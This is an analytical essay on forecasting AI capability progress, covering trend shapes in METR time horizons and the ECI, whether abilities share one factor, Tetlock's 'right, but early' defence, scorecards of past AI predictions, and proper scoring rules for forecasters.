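Growth was faster again in 2026. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its published scale had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The record rose from 154 in January to 174 in November, a rate of about 24 points a year and a pace factor of 1.7. This rate is slightly overstated because the period ends on the day of a new record.

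METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This is only partly independent confirmation because, according to Mowshowitz, the finding also relies on the ECI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

### The same points, three curves

For the same models, the ECI rises in a straight line while time horizons rise exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), which accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Adding 0.55 to *C* therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6.

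Whether progress is exponential depends on what one measures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a measure of AI capability whose units are all the same size, as degrees Celsius are. Without one, a claim that AI is speeding up or levelling off applies only to the measure used. Claims about which of two models is ahead are safer, because stretching part of a scale changes the shape of a curve but not the order of the models.

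Even on a single measure, it is hard to tell the form of the curve from early data. The table shows three hypothetical time horizons that all start at one hour. The exponential is 2^(*t*), where *t* is time in half-years. The faster curve is 2^(*t* + 0.02*t*²), so each doubling takes slightly less time than the one before. The S-curve is 100/(1 + 99/2^(*t*)), which never exceeds 100 hours.

| Time | S-curve (hours) | Exponential (hours) | Faster than exponential (hours) |
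|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 3.9 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 7.5 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 2 years | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 years | 39 | 64 | 105 |
| 4 years | 72 | 256 | 622 |
| 5 years | 91 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

After two years, the highest curve is 1.4 times the lowest. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could tell the curves apart at that point. Three years later, they differ by a factor of 45. A forecaster who chose the wrong curve would have made a shape error, but until about the third year it would have looked like a small error in the doubling time.

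### A turning point in June

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. On that curve, growth starts to slow after 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

They also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for its ability to reason at length. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about the start of July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves can keep growing much like an exponential for as long as new curves keep starting. On this view,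 past growth depended on a series of breakthroughs, and growth will stop if the breakthroughs stop.

The single S-curve fitted the data far more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured the errors in raw minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10 per cent error on a 170-minute horizon adds 289 to the sum of squares, while a 100 per cent error on a 5-minute horizon adds 25. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so the scoring favored the S-curve, which also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and offer their model as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

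New measurements soon counted against the single S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. METR's estimated time horizons were then 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. Doubling these gives a ceiling of between three and five hours. METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, eleven days after the date on the paper. METR's revised tasks lengthened the horizons of o3 and GPT-5, but the ceiling is still at most about seven hours. That is well below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, though not below the bottom of its confidence interval.

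As a second test, the doubling time on an S-curve grows to twice its original length by the turning point. It should therefore have been getting longer throughout 2024 and 2025, but every estimate shows it getting shorter.

The model with two curves is harder to test, because METR's readings became unreliable in May 2026, just before the two forecasts were due to diverge. The ECI record rose by 5 points between early September and November, and METR still found exponential growth on some tasks in its November update. Neither result suggests a plateau in the five months after the predicted turning point. The model allows for another breakthrough, perhaps AI's growing share of AI research, which could explain the continued growth. But if any continued growth counts as evidence of a breakthrough, no measurement could contradict the model.

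It is also unsettled whether the trend is faster than exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which speeds up without limit. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours that month, and no model passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

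The shorter doubling times since then would fit either a curve that keeps accelerating or an exponential that became steeper once, when reasoning models arrived. The doubling time would keep falling in the first case and stay at about three or four months in the second.

### Seven systems out of 62

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast milestones from public records but concluded that the records were not good enough. He then audited the records up to 12 August 2026, using a selection of 62 AI systems.

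Only seven of the 62 models had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. None of the 35 open models had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. A line relating compute to capability can be fitted to any seven points, but these seven can't show whether a bend in the trend came from more compute, better algorithms or longer thinking before an answer. Forecasters need to know the cause to guess whether the bend will last.

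Costa also compared the horizons of seven models on METR's original tasks and on the revised set. One doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Changing the tasks therefore made the same models' progress look about a fifth faster. The pace factor of 2.1 compares a trend from the old tasks with horizons from the new ones. Dividing it by 1.2 to correct for the change gives about 1.8.

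Whether capability trends held for the multiple-choice test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depended on the units. A given difference between two models was about the same size on both tests when measured in log odds, but 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points.

The measurements also come from very few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73 per cent. By a standard index of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large independent sources. Costa selected the sample, so METR's share may be different across all AI measurement, but many forecasts use this evidence. Because the 52 results come from one set of tasks, any flaw in those tasks affects all of them.

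The audit weakens the claims about scale but does not overturn them. Time horizons and the ECI both grew between 1.5 and 2 times as fast in 2026 as their earlier trends implied, and the known flaws are too small to reverse that. The estimates of 1.7 for one measure and 1.8 for the other should not count as close agreement, because each has an error of at least a few tenths.

Claims about the shape of the curve are affected more. Leading benchmarks last only a year or two, so any long trend has to be joined together from several of them. If the scale is stretched by a fifth at one of the joins, the result looks just like an acceleration. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 per cent stretch would take between 23 and 31 models tested on both versions of a benchmark. METR re-tested 14 models when it changed its tasks in January 2026.

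## Why is the order sometimes easier to predict than the dates, and sometimes harder?

Faster growth in 2026 made many predicted dates too late. Such a mistake can also put milestones in the wrong order, depending on whether the tasks draw on the same underlying ability.

Suppose one general ability rises steadily, and tasks A, B and C become possible once it has risen by 2, 4 and 8 points. A forecaster expects it to rise one point a year, but it actually rises two.

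| Task | Rise needed | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Actual wait if C's field gains 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |

Each wait is the rise needed divided by the yearly rate. When all three tasks depend on the same ability, the wrong rate doubles every forecast wait but doesn't change the order, so the forecaster only has to know which tasks are harder to get the order right. In the last column, C depends on a separate ability that rises faster, and C comes before B. C needed twice as large a rise as B, so its ability had to rise more than twice as fast.

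### One ability or many

Researchers look for a common ability by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and finding the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this for 77 open models on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent.

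The figures are similar for newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models to one factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found 79 per cent for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Both papers took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so they do not independently confirm each other. Zhu also predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and a statistical model with three factors explained 81 per cent.

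The common factor is weaker in more varied data. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half the variation. Models score high on the second component if they are good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The factor is also weaker among the best models. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) calculated how many independent directions the scores on twelve benchmarks contain. The number would be 1 if all the benchmarks moved together and 12 if none were related. It was 2.1 for all 295 models but 4.8 for the better half of them. A large model beats a small one at nearly everything, while two leading models have different strengths.

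High correlations do not prove that one ability drives all the others, because any two scores that rise over time will be correlated. Zhu's leading factor closely tracks models' release dates. After removing the effect of date, the factor explained 60 per cent of the variation that benchmarks share, down from 75 per cent, though the size of that drop is very uncertain.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, developers improve one underlying ability and the model gets better at everything, so difficulty determines the order of milestones. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately and the scores rise together because customers want all of them, so developers' priorities largely determine the order. The benchmarks in these studies also test work on a computer, so a forecaster could not use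 even a strong common factor to predict whether robots will fold laundry before AI proves new theorems.

### Answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. A computer can grade code or a formal proof quickly and repeatedly, but it has no such test for a research idea. AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a task is easier to train for if people agree on what a good answer is and a check takes seconds. It also helps if checks can run in parallel, closely track quality, and rank answers rather than only pass or fail them.

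Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of capability before and after developers began training models to reason. Three of the measures, which rely mostly on programming and mathematics, rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not speed up. A field that progresses two to three times as fast as another can reach its milestone first even if it started up to two or three times as far away, so uneven acceleration can change the order in which milestones are reached.

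The WeirdML comparison is weak on its own. A computer can check the answers to its problems too, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may have been slower because recent training has not focused on this setting. The data also included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

AI progresses at different speeds even among fields with clear answers. METR found in 2025 that time horizons for programming, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. If two fields both started at 100 minutes, after a year the fastest-doubling one would reach about 107 hours and the slowest less than seven hours. These estimates are noisy, so the true range is probably narrower.

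How easily answers can be checked helps explain the largest errors of order in the researcher surveys, which put mathematics decades too late. Considering this can also help forecasters avoid such errors. Early in 2025, an Epoch AI article predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman at abstract tasks with easily verified answers but remain narrow. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that forecast well. The forecast was based on how developers train models, whereas many survey respondents probably considered how hard the problems are for people.

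### What laboratories choose to train

A task can be easy to check and still see little progress if nobody trains models to do it. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI laboratories and at the companies that sell them training tasks. The founder of one supplier said that laboratories look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Laboratories first wanted tasks in mathematics and coding. Demand for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, then grew quickly, while one person thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking.

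A single training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. This money goes to fields with paying customers, which helps explain why AI has solved famous problems in mathematics but has not beaten Angry Birds.

The effects of attention and checkability are hard to separate because developers prefer tasks they can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examines 55 automated improvement loops across 22 fields. In each loop, a system makes a change, tests the result and tries again. Fields whose results are harder to check have fewer loops (rank correlation −0.75), and the relationship stays strong after allowing for how capable models already are in each field. But the number of loops measures where people are working, not how fast a field is improving, so checkability may matter partly because it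 attracts effort.

Difficulty still matters within a field. Barber and Denain's sources wanted models to succeed at a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, because a model that always fails gets no signal about what works. As training improves the model, it can start to do harder tasks. A forecaster can therefore expect models to manage easier programming tasks before harder ones of the same kind, even without knowing whether they will improve faster at programming than at office work.

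### Waiting for the slowest part

Many milestones need several abilities at once. To fold laundry like a shop employee, a robot has to recognise a crumpled shirt, handle it and work quickly, and it reaches the milestone only when all three abilities are good enough.

Suppose a milestone needs three abilities, each with an even chance of being ready by 2030. The chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight if they develop independently, and one in two if they rise together, as in Epoch AI's deep world. A forecaster who looks only at the most impressive ability will place the milestone too early, especially if the abilities develop independently.

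*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites an example from software. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, used AI to build an app called MenuGen. The app seemed 80 per cent finished as a demonstration, but was only about 20 per cent finished. The remaining work can be slow even if AI writes most of the code. In mathematics, the writing rather than the proofs held up Cotra's milestone of a journal paper.

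### Rising tides

If abilities develop separately, automation might arrive in sudden jumps, with AI failing at a group of tasks one year and doing nearly all of them the next. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this on ordinary work. They started from a US government list of what people do in each occupation and kept tasks for which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They then wrote realistic examples of 6,648 of these tasks. The examples included all the necessary information and required a written answer.

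Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered the examples. People with experience in each occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average employee's work. In 60,845 evaluations, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 per cent scored 9.

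Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rates rose across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, measured in log odds. Gains were also broadly similar across types of job, with a few exceptions.

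How long a task takes people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. A tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate from 60 per cent to about 53. Mertens and colleagues' re-estimate of METR's data implies that the same increase would lower it from 60 per cent to about 34. In half of the 22 job families, length had no clear relationship with success. Moravec's paradox was an early sign that the tasks people find hard can differ from those machines find hard, but here the mismatch appears among purely written tasks.

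If all tasks improve together, as these results suggest, the tasks that AI does best now should remain the ones it does best. That makes the order easier to predict, but many tasks are nearly tied. At the measured rate, a task ten times as long reaches the same success rate only about nine months later, while a typical task takes nearly eight years to go from 20 to 80 per cent. Small differences in difficulty, or in how strictly somebody grades the work, can therefore reverse the order in which two tasks reach a given success rate.

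The type of work affects success more than its length does. Success ranged from 50 per cent on legal tasks to 69 per cent on the written parts of installation and repair jobs, a gap equal to more than two years of progress. Lawyers may judge more strictly than mechanics, which could explain part of the gap.

The survey could also have missed some jumps. It left out tasks that require opening files, using software or dealing with other people over several exchanges, and it limited answers to 700 words. A model may fail at a real project because it lacks one ability that a written exercise doesn't test. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would also make length seem to matter less than it does, though Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by more than a factor of five to explain the difference from METR's results.

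### Right order, wrong dates

When AI improves gradually at a task, the date of a milestone depends heavily on the standard for success. In this survey, the odds of an acceptable answer grew by a little over 40 per cent a year. At that rate, if AI does a task acceptably 60 per cent of the time, its success rate would reach 80 per cent in just under three years and 95 per cent in about seven. Two forecasters who agree about the order of tasks and the pace of progress could still be four years apart on when AI "can do" one of them if one sets the standard at 80 per cent and the other at 95.

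Getting the pace wrong also causes the largest errors in the most distant dates, as with task C. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will do most of their tasks acceptably 88 to 97 per cent of the time. They regard this as an upper bound because progress might slow, but progress on other measures of capability sped up in 2026, so the projection may be too low.

Changes of method can shift the dates suddenly. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved the performance of OpenAI's o1 on a science test for graduate students as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training compute would have. With compute growing 4.8 times a year, that single change equalled about 17 months of progress. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI found both a one-off jump and a steeper trend afterwards. Forecasts that extended the earlier trend were therefore late by a fixed amount because of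 the jump, and also predicted too slow a pace after it.

A new method preserves the order in which AI systems master tasks only if it helps all tasks about equally. Reasoning training seems to have helped mathematics and programming most, so it caused errors in both the predicted dates and the predicted order.

Investment can change faster than technology. Barber and Denain report a projection that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development would roughly double in 2026, to about $19 billion. If a group of tasks needs a model trained with a hundred times more compute, developers will reach it in about three years if training compute grows 4.8 times a year, but in 6.6 years if growth slows and compute only doubles each year. The slowdown would delay all the tasks without changing their order. In a contingent world, however, developers short of money would probably drop the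 least profitable tasks first, which would change the order too.

### Impressive and useful

Forecasts of AI capability and use can need different dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, said that models become "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", meaning people who expect human-level AI soon. He thought that models become useful only at the slower rate that people with long timelines predict.

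The 2025 forecasting survey is mixed evidence for this view. Its respondents, who expected fast progress, were mostly right about benchmarks but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Revenue reflects use more closely than benchmark scores do, so the underestimate counts against Patel. But customers may pay for tools before the tools help them get much more done.

In software development, the evidence from 2025 fits Patel's view better. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Developers wrote more code with AI, but their companies did not deliver software measurably faster. Meanwhile, the best AI score on the engineering benchmark RE-Bench reached human expert level, much as the optimists had forecast.

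Both can be true because writing code is only part of the job. If coding takes 30 per cent of the time between a request and a finished product, making it three times as fast saves only 20 per cent of the total, and making it instantaneous saves 30 per cent. Extra time spent reviewing the additional code could cancel much of that saving. The Faros data were collected before the coding agents of 2026, which can complete much larger tasks, so the data do not show whether the gap has since narrowed.

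AI use can also spread across jobs in a different order from AI capability. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, computer and mathematical jobs had one of the lower success rates, 56 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners. Yet Barber and Denain describe coding as already a huge market. The survey understates what AI can do for programmers, because models had no tools and could write only short answers. But models also received all the information they needed, whereas in a hospital or an office somebody has to collect it and connect the AI to existing systems. Mertens and colleagues note that cost or regulation can prevent this even when the AI could do the task.

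## When is "right, but early" a fair claim?

When a predicted date passes without the event, forecasters often say that they were right, but early, and that the event is still coming. The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard this so often that he listed it among forecasters' standard excuses in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Tetlock's book reports on almost twenty years of work. He recruited 284 people whose jobs included commenting or advising on politics and economics, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, not the Armstrong who graded Kurzweil.) A typical question offered three outcomes. The example in Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, is economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above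 3.25 per cent, with ten points to divide among the three. The experts did barely better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent past would continue.

Experience made little difference to forecasters' accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. Tetlock found that people who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, whom he called foxes, forecast better than people who explain everything with one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs.

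LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences that experts gave for failed forecasts. One was bad timing. The others were that the event had almost happened, that an unlikely shock had intervened, that the test was logically flawed, that nobody can predict such things, that they had erred on the safe side, and that they had been unlucky. Hedgehogs relied on these defences most.

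The defences helped experts avoid changing their minds. Tetlock used each expert's own stated probabilities to calculate how far they should change their confidence in a theory after a surprise. When their forecasts failed, foxes moved 59 per cent of that distance and hedgehogs 19 per cent. If an expert should have dropped from 80 per cent confidence to 50, a typical fox would have dropped to about 62 and a typical hedgehog to about 74. When their forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs moved 80 per cent of the way.

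Tetlock also tried adjusting the scores to account for the experts' defences. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both hedgehogs and foxes, so the gap between them remained. The two groups disputed what had happened about equally often, so allowing for those disputes didn't narrow the gap either. Partial credit for near misses did narrow it, because hedgehogs had more misses, but only implausibly generous credit closed it. Collins adds that almost none of the experts who claimed a near miss gave their rivals the same credit.

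### What an order is worth

If forecasters can always defend a prediction by asking for more time, a prediction that something will eventually happen can't fail, because it might still come true later. Such a prediction will also often come true even if the forecaster had no insight. An event with a 5 per cent chance of happening each year has about an even chance of happening within 14 years and a 92 per cent chance within 50. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs complained that his questions covered too short a period to show the great trends of history. But Collins points out that they held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could have been right about those trends.

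A forecast can be informative even if all its dates are wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a particular order of milestones a 60 per cent chance, while other informed people give it 10 per cent. If the milestones arrive in that order, the result favours the forecaster's view by six to one. If the others had also given it 60 per cent, the result would not be evidence about who understands the subject better. The six-to-one ratio holds even if every wait was two or three times as long as forecast, because the order is the same. The wrong dates are still evidence against the forecaster's view of the pace.

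A correct order is less impressive when many people are guessing. If 120 forecasters each pick a different order for five milestones, one of them is bound to be right. In its summary of a talk by Tetlock, the Long Now Foundation (2007) credits hedgehogs with occasionally getting the farthest-out predictions right, and the same caution applies to that.

Tschoegl and Armstrong give a different reason for listening to hedgehogs. When Tschoegl forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, he noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of plausible outcomes as well as the average. A bold forecaster who is usually wrong can be useful to them, but that doesn't excuse getting the date wrong.

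### Four tests

The timing defence is fair if the forecaster ran a real risk of losing the argument. That requires four things.

**A forecaster can fairly claim to have been "right, but early" only if they wrote down the order of events beforehand.** Memory is unreliable, since Tetlock's experts remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario meets this condition because he published its sequence, from chatbots to agents, before ChatGPT came out. Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions don't, because they all had the same deadline and so gave no order.

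**The order differed from what informed people already expected.** The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, includes one prediction that meets this test and one that probably doesn't. In 2020 it predicted that attention-based networks, the design behind modern language models, would move on to computer vision and set records there. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* dates this prediction to before Google published its Vision Transformer, when the leading image classifiers still used another design. The 2019 edition predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. Waymo, the leader, had taken almost ten years to drive its first 10 million, so most people in the field probably expected the same.

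**The forecaster states a pace factor and its limits.** Lifland and colleagues have done this for their scenario, *AI 2027*. They calculated that automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent, so a much longer wait would count against them. The State of AI team's forecast that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, would be worth $500 billion by late 2022 fails this test. The team now says ASML took years longer to approach that figure, but gives no pace factor. No sensible factor would have fitted the first year anyway, because ASML's value fell from roughly $300 billion to $165 billion.

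**The same slowdown factor should fit later events.** Simon and Newell do better on this test, since their theorem and their chess champion both took about four times as long as predicted. But at that pace psychologists would have been writing most of their theories as programs by the late 1990s, and they still don't. *AI 2027* has not passed yet, because each assessment of its predictions so far has given a different factor.

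### Sixty-nine predictions

The State of AI team publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them twelve months later. Of the 69 graded predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for the partial hits. The State of AI Report describes what the misses have in common as "timing, more than direction."

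The team gives examples but no count. One is a 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later the team marked it a miss, commenting "let's give it another year", and it thinks events have since overtaken the prediction. Another candidate is the 2022 prediction that a prominent chip start-up would close or sell for less than half its last valuation. The team marked that a miss in 2023. In July 2024 SoftBank bought Graphcore, reportedly for about $600 million. Investors had valued the company at $2.8 billion in 2020.

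Some of the other misses were errors of shape, which extra time would not correct. The team expected investment in humanoid robots to tail off in 2025, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. It also expected Apple's research to speed up the trend towards AI that runs on personal devices, and now thinks it was right about the trend but wrong about the company.

The team defends its one-year deadlines by arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". This answers the objection about endless delay. But a prediction that comes true nine months late gets the same mark as one that never comes true, so the hit rate can't show whether the team is more like P or Q.

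Predictions with a deadline can also be marked generously. The full scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, gives a hit to a 2021 prediction that small models would match the best accuracy on the image test ImageNet with a tenth of the parameters. The model it cites scored 89.5 per cent against 90.9, with about a fifth of the parameters. The scorecard also gives a hit to a prediction of the first model with ten trillion parameters, because Microsoft demonstrated that it could train models of that size. Under the team's own rules, a threshold that someone approached but did not cross is a partial hit. Reclassifying both predictions as partial hits would lower the strict hit rate slightly, to 45 per cent. The team publishes its reasons alongside the original wording, so anyone can make such corrections.

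### Chips and the trade war

In mid-2018 the team predicted that within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. In 2019 it graded this "Did not happen", but it points out that by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

The prediction was certainly on record. But it was one of eight with the same deadline, so, as with Simon and Newell's predictions, there was no predicted order in which the events would happen.

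The prediction went partly against expectations. In April 2018 the US government had banned American companies from selling parts to the Chinese phone maker ZTE, and that August the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors* (2018) called chips a strategic American advantage in the AI race. So informed people already saw chips as a source of national power. Extending the dispute to companies in Taiwan and South Korea was a bolder idea. Market analysts seem not to have been worried, since Silicon Semiconductor's *2018* (2019) reports that they raised their chip sales forecasts in the middle of that year, just as the tariffs began. But sales forecasts for a single year are weak evidence about trade policy.

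Nobody stated a pace factor, and trying to work one out now shows why it should be stated first. If the predicted event is the broad export controls of October 2022, the wait was more than four years instead of one, which gives a factor of a little under a quarter. But in May 2020 the United States had already restricted foreign factories from using American equipment to make Huawei's chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The 2020 restriction fits the prediction's wording at least as well and gives a factor of about a half. The size of the error therefore changes by a factor of two depending on which event is chosen afterwards.

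No single slowdown factor fits the rest of the 2018 list either. The team predicted a breakthrough at the video game StarCraft, and DeepMind's AlphaStar beat one of the world's strongest players 5–0 within the year. If progress had run at a quarter of the predicted speed, that could have taken four years. The team deserves some credit for seeing where the trade war was heading, but not for being right at a slower pace, and it was right to leave the grade as a miss. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that the battle over chip exports would come in 2024. The controls came in 2022, so the team's forecast looks early and his looks late.

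### A law and two safeguards

How much a wrong date matters depends on how the forecast is used. Suppose a law takes three years to pass, and legislators want it in force when a dangerous capability arrives. If they expect the capability in six years, they can wait three years before starting. If it arrives in three years instead, they will have only just begun, and the country will spend the next three years without the law. If it arrives in twelve, the law will take effect six years too soon. Companies will pay to comply with rules about a danger that doesn't exist yet, and the rules may be out of date when it does.

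Being late and being early needn't do equal harm. Suppose a year of having the law too late does five times as much harm as a year of having it too soon, and let *p* be the chance that the capability arrives before the law does. Bringing the law forward by a month prevents five units of harm with probability *p* and adds one unit with probability 1 − *p*. This is worth doing as long as 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the legislators should aim for the date at which *p* is one in six.

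That can be much earlier than the median. Among RAND's experts, a quarter of the answers typically fell within the first two-thirds of the median wait. If the legislators' uncertainty has the same spread, a median of six years means a one-in-four chance within four years. The one-in-six date is even earlier, so they should start within a year instead of waiting three. If a premature law did more harm than a late one, perhaps by blocking useful medical tools, the same calculation would put the target after the median.

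A scale error may also make no difference to the decision. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published two dates for automated coding, mid-2027 and early 2028. A law that takes three years to complete, if begun that month, would come too late for either date.

Suppose a team must build two safeguards, one against AI hacking and one against AI help with biological weapons. Each takes three years, and the team can work on only one at a time. It expects the hacking danger in three years and the biological one in nine. The table shows the total years of unguarded danger if the dangers arrive in the expected order but at various paces.

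| Pace factor | Hacking danger arrives (year) | Biological danger arrives (year) | Unguarded years, hacking first | Unguarded years, biology first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Building the wrong safeguard first leaves three unguarded years even if progress is exactly as fast as predicted. With the right one first, there is only one unguarded year if progress is 1.5 times as fast as predicted. If progress is slower than predicted, the error does even less harm with this order, because the team finishes the first safeguard early and only has to maintain it until it is needed. The order doesn't matter at half the predicted pace, because there is time to build both safeguards either way. At three times the pace, both orders leave five unguarded years, so the order matters only if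 one danger is more harmful than the other.

A forecast that separates the two dangers may be more useful to this team than one with accurate dates. *AI 2027* has both arrive in the same model in late 2025, so the team can't use it to decide which safeguard to build first, even if the AI Futures Project graded both predictions fairly.

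## How should forecasters of AI progress be scored?

A hit rate like the State of AI team's suits predictions that are simply right or wrong. Most forecasters of AI now state probabilities, which need a score that gives them no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

### Three penalties

Proper scoring rules meet this need. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if any answer other than the forecaster's true belief has a worse expected score. They treat a score as a reward, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent papers treat it as a penalty. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

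Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). Stating 70 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Stating 100 per cent lowers it to 0.30, so the forecaster does better by pretending to be certain.

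The Brier score, familiar from Levermore's grading, squares the gap:

Brier = (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome. Now stating 70 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.21 and stating 100 per cent gives 0.30, so honesty pays.

The logarithmic score depends only on *q*, the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −log₂ *q*

A forecaster who gave a milestone a 70 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.51 bits if it arrives and 1.74 bits if it doesn't. Each extra bit means the forecaster gave the outcome half as much probability. The penalty is infinite for anyone who gave the outcome no chance.

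The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event that forecasters thought unlikely happens. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. If each group's average is treated as one forecast, the Brier scores are similar, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The logarithmic scores are further apart, at 5.4 and 3.5 bits, because they depend on the ratio between the two probabilities, and the experts' was nearly four times as high.

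The Brier score can also undervalue knowledge of unlikely events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a contest in which half the questions are coin flips and half are about events with a 5 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts every unlikely event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the unlikely events but is somewhat better than chance on the coin flips averages about 0.10 and wins. This is a drawback when scoring AI forecasts, because forecasters had thought several of the most important AI milestones improbable.

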